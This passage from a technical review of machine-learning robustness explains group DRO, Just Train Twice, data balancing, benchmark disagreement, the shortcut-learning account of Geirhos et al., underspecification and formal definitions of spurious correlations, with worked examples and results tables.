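4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: *θ* ← *θ* − *η<sub>θ</sub> q<sub>g</sub>* ∇*ℓ*.

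For example, suppose the four Waterbirds groups each have a weight of 0.25, *η<sub>q</sub>* is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.2), or 1.221, which gives 0.305. It then divides all four weights by their sum, 1.055, so waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.289 and the other groups have 0.237 each. If the loss had been 0.1, the weight would have risen only to 0.252.

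The differences build up over many steps. If the algorithm drew each group ten times and the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups, waterbirds on land would reach a weight of 0.69. In practice the losses change as the model learns, and a group's weight stops growing once its loss is no longer higher than the others'.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) simplifies the method to repeatedly finding the group with the highest loss and training only on that group. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so theirs shifts the group weights gradually. Practical versions process a batch of examples at a time. In the version *CTC-DRO* (2025) describes for speech recognition, each group's average loss in the batch replaces the single loss in step 2.

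For convex loss functions, Sagawa et al. proved that the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of training steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for using the algorithm on them is experimental. Its running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

### Results and the need for regularization

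The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each image dataset and BERT on MultiNLI, once with ERM and once with group DRO. The table gives test accuracy under three training regimes.

| Training regime | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
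| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. All these models were overparameterized, meaning large enough to fit every training example, and by the end of training even their worst group had a training accuracy of at least 99%. When the loss is close to zero on every example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both near their minimum, so the same models are solutions for both ERM and group DRO. On Waterbirds, the ERM model classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land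 correctly but only 60% of the test images in that group. Group DRO cannot correct these test errors because they do not appear in training.

The Waterbirds result doesn't fit this account perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO performs similarly to ERM in this regime, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 17 points higher, far more than the test set's sampling error of about two points. Two objectives with the same solutions can still lead training to different ones. That may have happened here, but the paper does not investigate it.

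The remedy was regularization, which here means anything that stops a model from fitting every training example. One kind adds a penalty *λ*‖*θ*‖² to the loss to keep the parameters small. The researchers raised *λ* from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other kind, early stopping, ends training after fewer passes through the data. They cut the number of passes from 300 to one for the image networks on Waterbirds, from 50 to one for those on CelebA, and from 20 to three for BERT.

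A regularized model has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's advantage carried over to the test set. For ERM, regularization greatly reduced worst-group accuracy. The penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

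The contrast between 6.7% and 86.0% on Waterbirds exaggerates group DRO's advantage, because nobody who cared about the worst group would stop ERM after a single pass. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing each method's penalty and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO still did much better, reaching 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, and its average accuracy was only 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

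### Adjusting for group size

Small groups are easier to memorize, so their training loss is a poorer guide to their test loss. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding a term to each group's loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

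The researcher tunes the constant *C*. With *C* = 2, the best value in their Waterbirds experiments, the term is 2/√56 = 0.267 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 = 0.034 for landbirds on land. The smaller group therefore counts as the worse of the two unless its loss is at least 0.233 lower than the larger group's. The term is a heuristic based on statistical theory, where bounds on the gap between training and test loss often shrink with the square root of the sample size.

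On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. With *C* = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too strong, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

### Fixed weights and imperfect groups

A simpler way to protect small groups is to sample every group equally often and keep the group weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with the same tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far behind group DRO, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, slightly below ERM.

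Sagawa et al. also showed that training with fixed group weights cannot always produce the same solution as group DRO. Some set of weights does so if the loss is convex, but there may not be one otherwise. In their counterexample, which has only two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The counterexample doesn't show how often this happens in real networks.

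Group DRO also improved worst-group accuracy when the groups were specified imperfectly. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely correlated with gender in these photographs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody has thought of the spurious feature.

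### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, JTT, that doesn't need these labels during training. JTT first trains a model with ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with each of those examples repeated many times. The idea is that a model relies on the spurious feature early in training, so its mistakes should mostly be examples for which that feature gives the wrong answer.

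Liu and colleagues added a fourth dataset, CivilComments. Its task is to label online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

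JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of its mistakes. Going by the figures Liu and colleagues give for each group, a little over half of the mistakes must have been waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. The researchers think the first model missed these because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set.

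Repeating these examples helped too. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced every example on the list with a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86%. So JTT seems to work by changing how much each group and label counts, and the particular examples it repeats matter little.

JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train the first model. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM's scores in the table. But a small set of labels can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), JTT reached 86.9%, though with a twentieth it reached only 76.0%.

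### Subsampling and class balancing

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether simply balancing the data would work as well. They tested subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest, and reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often. Both methods can also balance classes instead of groups, in which case the training data need no group labels. For every method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and used worst-group validation accuracy to choose among them and to decide when to stop training.

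| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Subsampled classes | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighted classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighted groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
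| Subsampled groups | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The best score on Waterbirds came from subsampling each of the four groups to 56 images, or 224 in total. The other 95% of the training set did not help. So few images were enough partly because the network already had features from pretraining on ImageNet, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is too easy.

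In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in the original paper and 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The objective was the same, so careful tuning on group labels probably explains much of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the mean score fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. A new method's lead over a published ERM score may therefore come from better tuning.

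Group DRO still beat the next best method by 8.4 points on MultiNLI. Few of the examples there contain negation words, so balancing the groups changes the training distribution far more than the problem requires. Subsampling, for example, would keep only 9,126 of 206,175 examples. Group DRO can instead limit a rare group's extra weight to the times when its loss is high.

Subsampling and reweighting both balance the groups, but they behave differently in large models. A linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data, without regularization, settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The examples nearest that boundary determine where it lies. Reweighting doesn't change which examples those are, but subsampling can remove them. Deep networks showed a similar pattern. When Idrissi and colleagues switched off early stopping and strong penalties, the mean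 score fell by 12 points for reweighted groups and 10.3 for group DRO, but only by 1.5 for subsampled groups. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier of this kind, discarding data to balance the groups can lower the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned newer networks without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes by sampling each equally often helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. The researchers think the models overfitted to the few examples in both the rare class and a rare group, since training repeats those most often.

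Subsampling the classes helped on CelebA because the only small group, blond men, belongs to the rare class, so all of them are kept. It hurt on Waterbirds because cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Discarding only part of the larger class and then sampling the classes at equal rates gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CivilComments, at 81.1% and 77.6%. LaBonte and colleagues could also choose among these methods without group labels, since choosing by worst-class accuracy gave the same method as choosing by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

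### Benchmarks that disagree

By 2023 there were dozens of methods and a growing list of datasets to test them on. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the datasets. In published results for 22 methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of objects photographed in varied settings, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer of a network, was second worst on NICO++. In the paper's own runs, eight methods each came first on at least one of eleven benchmarks.

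They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- ERM failure: a model trained with ERM does much worse on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last requirement depends on a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic *K*, which compares an ERM model with a model trained on a loss that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size:

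$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here *X*<sub>worst</sub> and *Y*<sub>worst</sub> are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, and *P* is the probability a model gives to the right labels. *K* is high when reweighting helps the worst group a lot, which suggests that the spurious feature is what makes the task hard. A copy of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds had the same *K* as the original, as one would hope.

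The table shows some of the results. The first column is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups, and the second is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, both in percentage points. A benchmark's convergent validity score is higher when its agreement with other benchmarks falls more steeply as their *K* differs more from its own.

| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | *K* |
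|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues argue against using CelebA as a benchmark, because its labels reduce gender to two categories that an outside annotator assigned. ImageNetBG, which consists of the unedited ImageNet-9 pictures from Xiao and colleagues, meets none. This doesn't undermine the original study, which measured the effect of backgrounds by editing those pictures.

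MultiNLI fails only on convergent validity, and the evidence for that failure is weak. Its *K* comes from BERT, while those of the image benchmarks come from ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues note that values from different models are not comparable. Still, its low *K* fits Idrissi and colleagues' view that negation words are a minor problem in this dataset. NICO++ has an even lower *K*, −0.47, so its disagreement with Waterbirds may just mean that its difficulty comes from something other than spurious features.

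Bell and colleagues suggest calculating *K* for a new dataset and using whichever method did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K*. They tested this on eight datasets, and it gave the best or joint best result on five. On average, worst-group accuracy was only about a third of a point higher than with group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. It was 2.2 points higher on one dataset and 3.6 points lower on another. The evidence that benchmarks give conflicting results is much stronger than the evidence that this way of choosing a method helps.

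### Choosing a method in 2025 and 2026

Waterbirds and CelebA remain standard tests. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses both and sorts competing methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all. This sorting is sensible because the labels are usually the main expense.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a similar arrangement. Its table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for last-layer retraining, which trains on the validation set's group labels, 89.9% for group DRO and 86.7% for JTT. DISC reaches 88.7% with no group labels. On CelebA, group DRO is slightly ahead of last-layer retraining, at 88.9% to 88.3%. The JTT scores on these two datasets are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2021, so the table probably combines results from papers with different tuning. Because tuning alone improved ERM so much,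 gaps of a few points in such a table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Some of the high scores may also reflect years of tuning methods to the same few thousand images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) notes that several methods exceed a reference score of 85.6% on Waterbirds and raises the possibility that they overfit to the benchmark.

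This work doesn't support using one method for every dataset. When the training data has group labels, group DRO is still a strong choice, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) calls the version with early stopping the most competitive one. Subsampling the groups is worth trying first because it is fast and has little to tune. When the training data has no group labels, a partly subsampled, class-balanced training set is a reasonable start. If the budget covers group labels for only a few hundred examples, the results of Liu, Idrissi and their colleagues suggest labeling validation examples.

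Published scores probably overstate how well any of these methods will work on a new problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* retested group DRO, last-layer retraining and other corrections on small datasets in which the spurious link was very strong and also held in the validation data. It argues that tests with easier tuning conditions overestimate practical robustness. Sagawa and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own balanced validation set. If the roughly 1,200 validation images in Waterbirds had the same proportions as the training set, only about 14 would show a waterbird on land, and each would change that group's accuracy by seven points.

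## The shortcut-learning account: Geirhos et al., 2020

By 2020, researchers had found failures of this kind in photographs, X-rays and text, but they mostly studied them separately and under different names, such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued that many of these failures are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. Their article is a perspective, a type of paper in which researchers argue for a way of looking at existing results. Its only new experiment is a toy example.

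Geirhos et al. also cited cases outside image recognition. BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension by relying on words such as "not", and models fell to chance on it when other researchers removed such clues. A hiring tool that Amazon developed preferred men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. A program meant to play Tetris paused the game to avoid losing.

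In each case, a system scored well without doing what its designers wanted. But the resemblance is loose, and the Tetris case fits the rest of the account poorly. Pausing would avoid defeat in new games too, so the program's failure came from the goal its designers set and didn't require a correlation to stop holding.

### Four nested sets of decision rules

A decision rule is any way of assigning outputs to inputs. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules into four sets, each contained in the one before. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from those of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger, so they have more white pixels.

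| Set | What a rule in it must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Nothing | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Rules that fit the training data | Classify the training pictures correctly | Memorize each training picture |
| Rules that pass an in-distribution test | Also classify new pictures with the same layout | Go by position, or count white pixels |
| The intended rule | Also classify pictures with a different layout or size | Go by shape |

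Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on these pictures. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once position no longer matched the label, because it had learned position instead of shape. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, since shape, position and pixel count all gave the same answers there. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because its filters treat all positions alike, so which shortcut a model learns depends on its design as well as on the data.

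A model that passes an out-of-distribution test may still rely on a shortcut, because the test detects only shortcuts that depend on what it changes. Varying object size would expose a network that counts white pixels, but a network that classifies by position would still pass.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

A model that relies on a shortcut passes an ordinary in-distribution test, whereas an overfitted model fails it because it has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Zech and colleagues made the same distinction for their pneumonia networks. They stopped training when the score on held-out X-rays from the training hospitals stopped improving, a standard guard against overfitting, and some of the networks still did significantly worse at other hospitals.

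More data of the same kind does not correct a shortcut, although adding data is the usual remedy for overfitting. A million more stars in the same two corners would leave the position rule just as accurate.

Both problems can occur in one model. The Waterbirds network fitted every training image of waterbirds on land but did poorly on new ones, probably because it had learned to rely on the background for most birds and had memorized many of the exceptions.

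### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of shortcut learning. The first is what they call shortcut opportunities: links in the data, such as the one between cows and grass, that let a model solve the task in an unintended way. Adding more data rarely removes them.

The second source is the way discriminative learning combines features. A discriminative model learns only to tell classes apart, so it can use any feature that does this and ignore the others. In extreme cases, a network's decision has depended on a single predictive pixel. A generative model learns to produce examples, so it has to account for much more of their content, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee better performance on unfamiliar data.

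With this second source of shortcuts, the feature does belong to the object, like the elephant skin in the cue-conflict test, but the network wrongly treats it as the object's whole definition.

Models that rely on shortcuts do generalize, but in unintended directions. For instance, standard networks confidently label some abstract patterns "guitar", presumably because the patterns share some feature with guitars. The 2020 paper raises, but does not settle, the separate question of how training favours one feature over another.

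### Rats, students and better tests

The paper compares these models to animals and students. In one experiment, rats seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint on the walls. This story comes from a conversation in the early 1990s, which one of the researchers later confirmed by email. Clever Hans is a much better documented example.

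In the student example, which is invented, Bob memorizes his history book and gets a better grade than Alice, who tries to understand the subject. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work showing that it helps on typical multiple-choice exams but fails on essays. These parallels show that very different learners can pass a test in unintended ways, but not that the mechanisms are alike.

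Geirhos and colleagues also take their main rule for interpreting results from the comparison with animals. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a simpler one is enough. Adapting this to machine learning, they argue that researchers shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its score.

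One way to apply the rule is to test a baseline that cannot use the intended features, such as a model that answers questions about a film without access to it. The hypothesis-only classifier for natural language inference is another example. Such a baseline explains a stronger model's score only up to the baseline's own score.

The paper recommends making out-of-distribution tests standard, and sets three conditions for a good one:

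- The test data differ clearly from the training data.
- There is a well-defined right answer. (White noise differs from photographs, but it has no correct label.)
- Most current models struggle with it.

The third condition directs effort to unsolved problems, but it also means scores on these tests don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. ImageNet-A, one of the recommended test sets, consists of photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong.

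### Sorting failures by how they show

The same shortcut can produce different symptoms in different tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three types of "stress test". A shifted test measures average performance on data from a different source. A stratified test divides ordinary test data into groups. A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These match three of the four ways a shortcut can show up or stay hidden.

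| Where the failure shows | Type of test | Example | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a new site | Shifted | Pneumonia networks at another hospital | Links that also hold at the new site |
| In a minority group | Stratified | Waterbirds on land | Features that nobody recorded |
| Under conflicting cues | Contrastive | X-rays with swapped laterality markers | Features that nobody thought to change |
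| Nowhere | In-distribution only | COVID-19 networks tested only on their own sources | Every shortcut |

A drop in performance at a new site is the hardest of these symptoms to interpret, because new scanners, patients or species can make a task harder for any model. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts from this general difficulty in systems that detect faked inputs. It argues that a shortcut causes a selective failure, and that diagnosing one requires changing the suspected factor while keeping the relevant content the same.

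For minority groups, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures reliance on a shortcut as the difference between the error in the worst group and the average error:

$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

In the cow and camel example, the grass rule has an average error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%, so the gap is 95 points. A model that misclassifies 6% of every group has a gap of zero. But the gap can also be large because one group is harder, for instance if the cows on sand are all far from the camera.

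Conflicting cues give more specific evidence because a model's answer can show which cue it followed. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. The reported shortcut rate is the share of all out-of-distribution attempts in which the robot tries the task that matches the visual cue instead of the instructed task. Unlike a drop in accuracy, this rate distinguishes following the wrong cue from other failures.

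Some shortcuts, like the one based on chest drains, also go undetected in an external test. Zech and colleagues suggest that a network could learn to associate portable scanners with pneumonia. Such a model "may even generalize well" to other hospitals, because the link reflects common medical practice. The shortcut would show up only in a test where scanner type doesn't predict pneumonia, such as one limited to portable X-rays.

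### The paper's account of the evidence

Geirhos and colleagues simplify some of the studies they rely on. They write that the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token, and could then predict reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

This retelling, like others, merges two networks. The near-perfect accuracy and the token come from the separate hospital-recognition network, while the evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital an image came from comes from the engineered-prevalence experiment. The claim that the network learned little is also too strong, because the jointly trained network did much better than guessing even within a single hospital. It must have learned something about pneumonia, or at least about things that accompany it there.

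The paper also cites Beery and colleagues for the claim that networks fail on cows away from grass, but that claim is based on a few photographs tagged by a commercial service. These simplifications don't undermine the general account, because the engineered-prevalence experiment and the tests with swapped backgrounds support the same points. But the evidence is less direct than it appears from this paper alone.

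### What counts as spurious

The most basic objection to the account is that it defines a shortcut as a departure from the intended rule, and people can disagree about what they intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder" but reply that people often have clear expectations. That reply is fair for the stars and moons example but less convincing in medicine, where, as they note, the aim may be to do better than people. A rule that no doctor would use could then be a discovery or a mistake.

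In statistics, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. For example, the tide and the amount of light at night are correlated because of the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not directly change the light. Machine-learning researchers usually have only observational data and must try to infer what causes what, so this definition is less objective in practice than it might seem. Knowing the causes would not always help either, since a white patch on an X-ray doesn't cause pneumonia but is what a radiologist looks for.

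In some tasks, the structure of the problem determines which information is relevant. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better at finding a function's lowest value. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale unevenly without changing the order does not affect their performance and should not affect the prediction. But when the functions were stretched, a model that used all the standard measurements of the function dropped from an *R*² of 0.85 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect. A model limited to measurements that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both the original and stretched functions. Since the right answers stayed the same, the first model must have relied on information that was irrelevant to the task, regardless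 of what anyone intended.

Another objection is that context can be legitimate evidence. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove for a form of regression that learning a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people use context too, recognizing objects faster in their expected settings, but that their answers suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing.

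It may be better to judge a model by how it performs when context is absent or misleading than to forbid it from using context at all. How the model will be used also matters, since a hospital's pneumonia rate helps rank patients pooled from two hospitals but not patients within one hospital.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues argue that only some of these failures come from a conflict between doing well in training and doing well in use, which is the usual explanation. They call those that do structural failures. In one example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The doctors may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so even the best possible model would score lower on the training data if it ignored the ink.

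Other failures occur because the training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. The stars and moons task is a clear example, because a network that used shape would have scored just as well as one that used position.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model, in which *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 5 days and *β* = 0.25 with *D* = 20 days. But under the first pair of values, about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak, and under the second, about 48%.

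They looked for this in real networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. They then tested the copies on strongly corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
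| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies are nearly identical on ImageNet but differ noticeably on pixelated images, which fits underspecification. These differences are small compared with the drop that all the copies share. The average copy lost 56 points on pixelated images, about 23 times the standard deviation across copies. Underspecification can explain why one copy is more robust than another, but it does not by itself explain why all of them do so badly.

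D'Amour and colleagues found that language models with nearly the same accuracy relied on gender to quite different degrees. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers then measured how closely each model's preference for linking "he" or "she" to a profession tracked the real share of women in it, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap rules, was almost unrelated to accuracy on MultiNLI, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

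This refines the account of Geirhos and colleagues, who had also noted that many rules pass the same test, and D'Amour and colleagues say they agree. The distinction matters in practice because avoiding a structural shortcut sacrifices some in-distribution accuracy, but where training is underspecified, someone can train several copies and keep the one that does best on a stress test without that loss. A stress test of one trained model is also weak evidence about its architecture unless researchers repeat the test with other seeds.

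### Recent formal definitions

Researchers have since tried to state precisely what a shortcut is, without agreeing on an answer. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) and *UNMASK* (2026) start from pairs of a label *y* and an attribute *a*. In *UNMASK*, a pair is a spurious correlation if the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data:

$$P_{\text{train}}(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y = y)$$

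Half of the photographs in the cow and camel collection show cows, but 95% of those with grass do, so grass meets the definition. Horns also meet it, unless someone has already decided to consider only irrelevant attributes. The more useful part of the definition is the distinction between attributes that correlate with the label and the smaller set that a trained model uses.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead define a shortcut by a model's mistakes when two features conflict. Their measure compares pairs of examples. *S*<sub>background</sub> covers pairs with the same animal on different backgrounds, and *S*<sub>animal</sub> covers pairs with different animals on the same background. Each is the share of pairs to which the model gives matching answers, minus the share whose true labels match. The shortcut bias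 is

$$\frac{S_{\text{animal}} - S_{\text{background}}}{2}$$

The grass rule gives different answers for two cows on different backgrounds, so *S*<sub>background</sub> is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a cow and a camel on grass, so *S*<sub>animal</sub> is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum, while a perfect model has a bias of 0. This measure works well for comparing two named features. But Li and colleagues also prove that if a core feature exists, every model with an accuracy between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. By that standard, a model that misclassifies only a few blurry photographs has a shortcut, so the term no longer distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary errors.

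Tanaka and colleagues use conditional independence. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part that meet two conditions:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but it adds none once the model is in use. Suppose some animals are too blurred to recognize. In the training set, a blurred animal on grass is a cow 95% of the time, so grass adds information. If the model is then used on images with equal numbers of each animal on each background, grass adds no information, so both conditions hold.

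The definition leaves out some cases that most people would call shortcuts. In the collection with reversed proportions, a blurred animal on grass is a camel 95% of the time. Grass still carries information there, so the second condition fails, even though the grass rule does worse on that collection than on any other. In the stars-and-moons example, shape already determines the label in training, so position adds nothing and the first condition fails, yet the network learned position. The definition therefore fits the structural failures that D'Amour and colleagues describe but excludes the underspecified ones. The looser 2020 definition, a rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution ones, covers both.

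## Why training favours spurious features: explanations since 2020

If the core feature is hard to make out in some training examples, a spurious feature can lower the loss by helping the network with those examples. It is harder to explain why a network relies on a spurious feature when it could get every training example right without it. Since 2020, researchers have traced this to the burden of memorizing exceptions, the simplicity of the spurious feature, its prominence in the input, and the order in which networks learn features.

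### Larger models, worse minority accuracy

In the group DRO experiments, models able to fit every training example did badly on their worst group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested whether model size itself caused this. They trained models of many sizes with upweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally.

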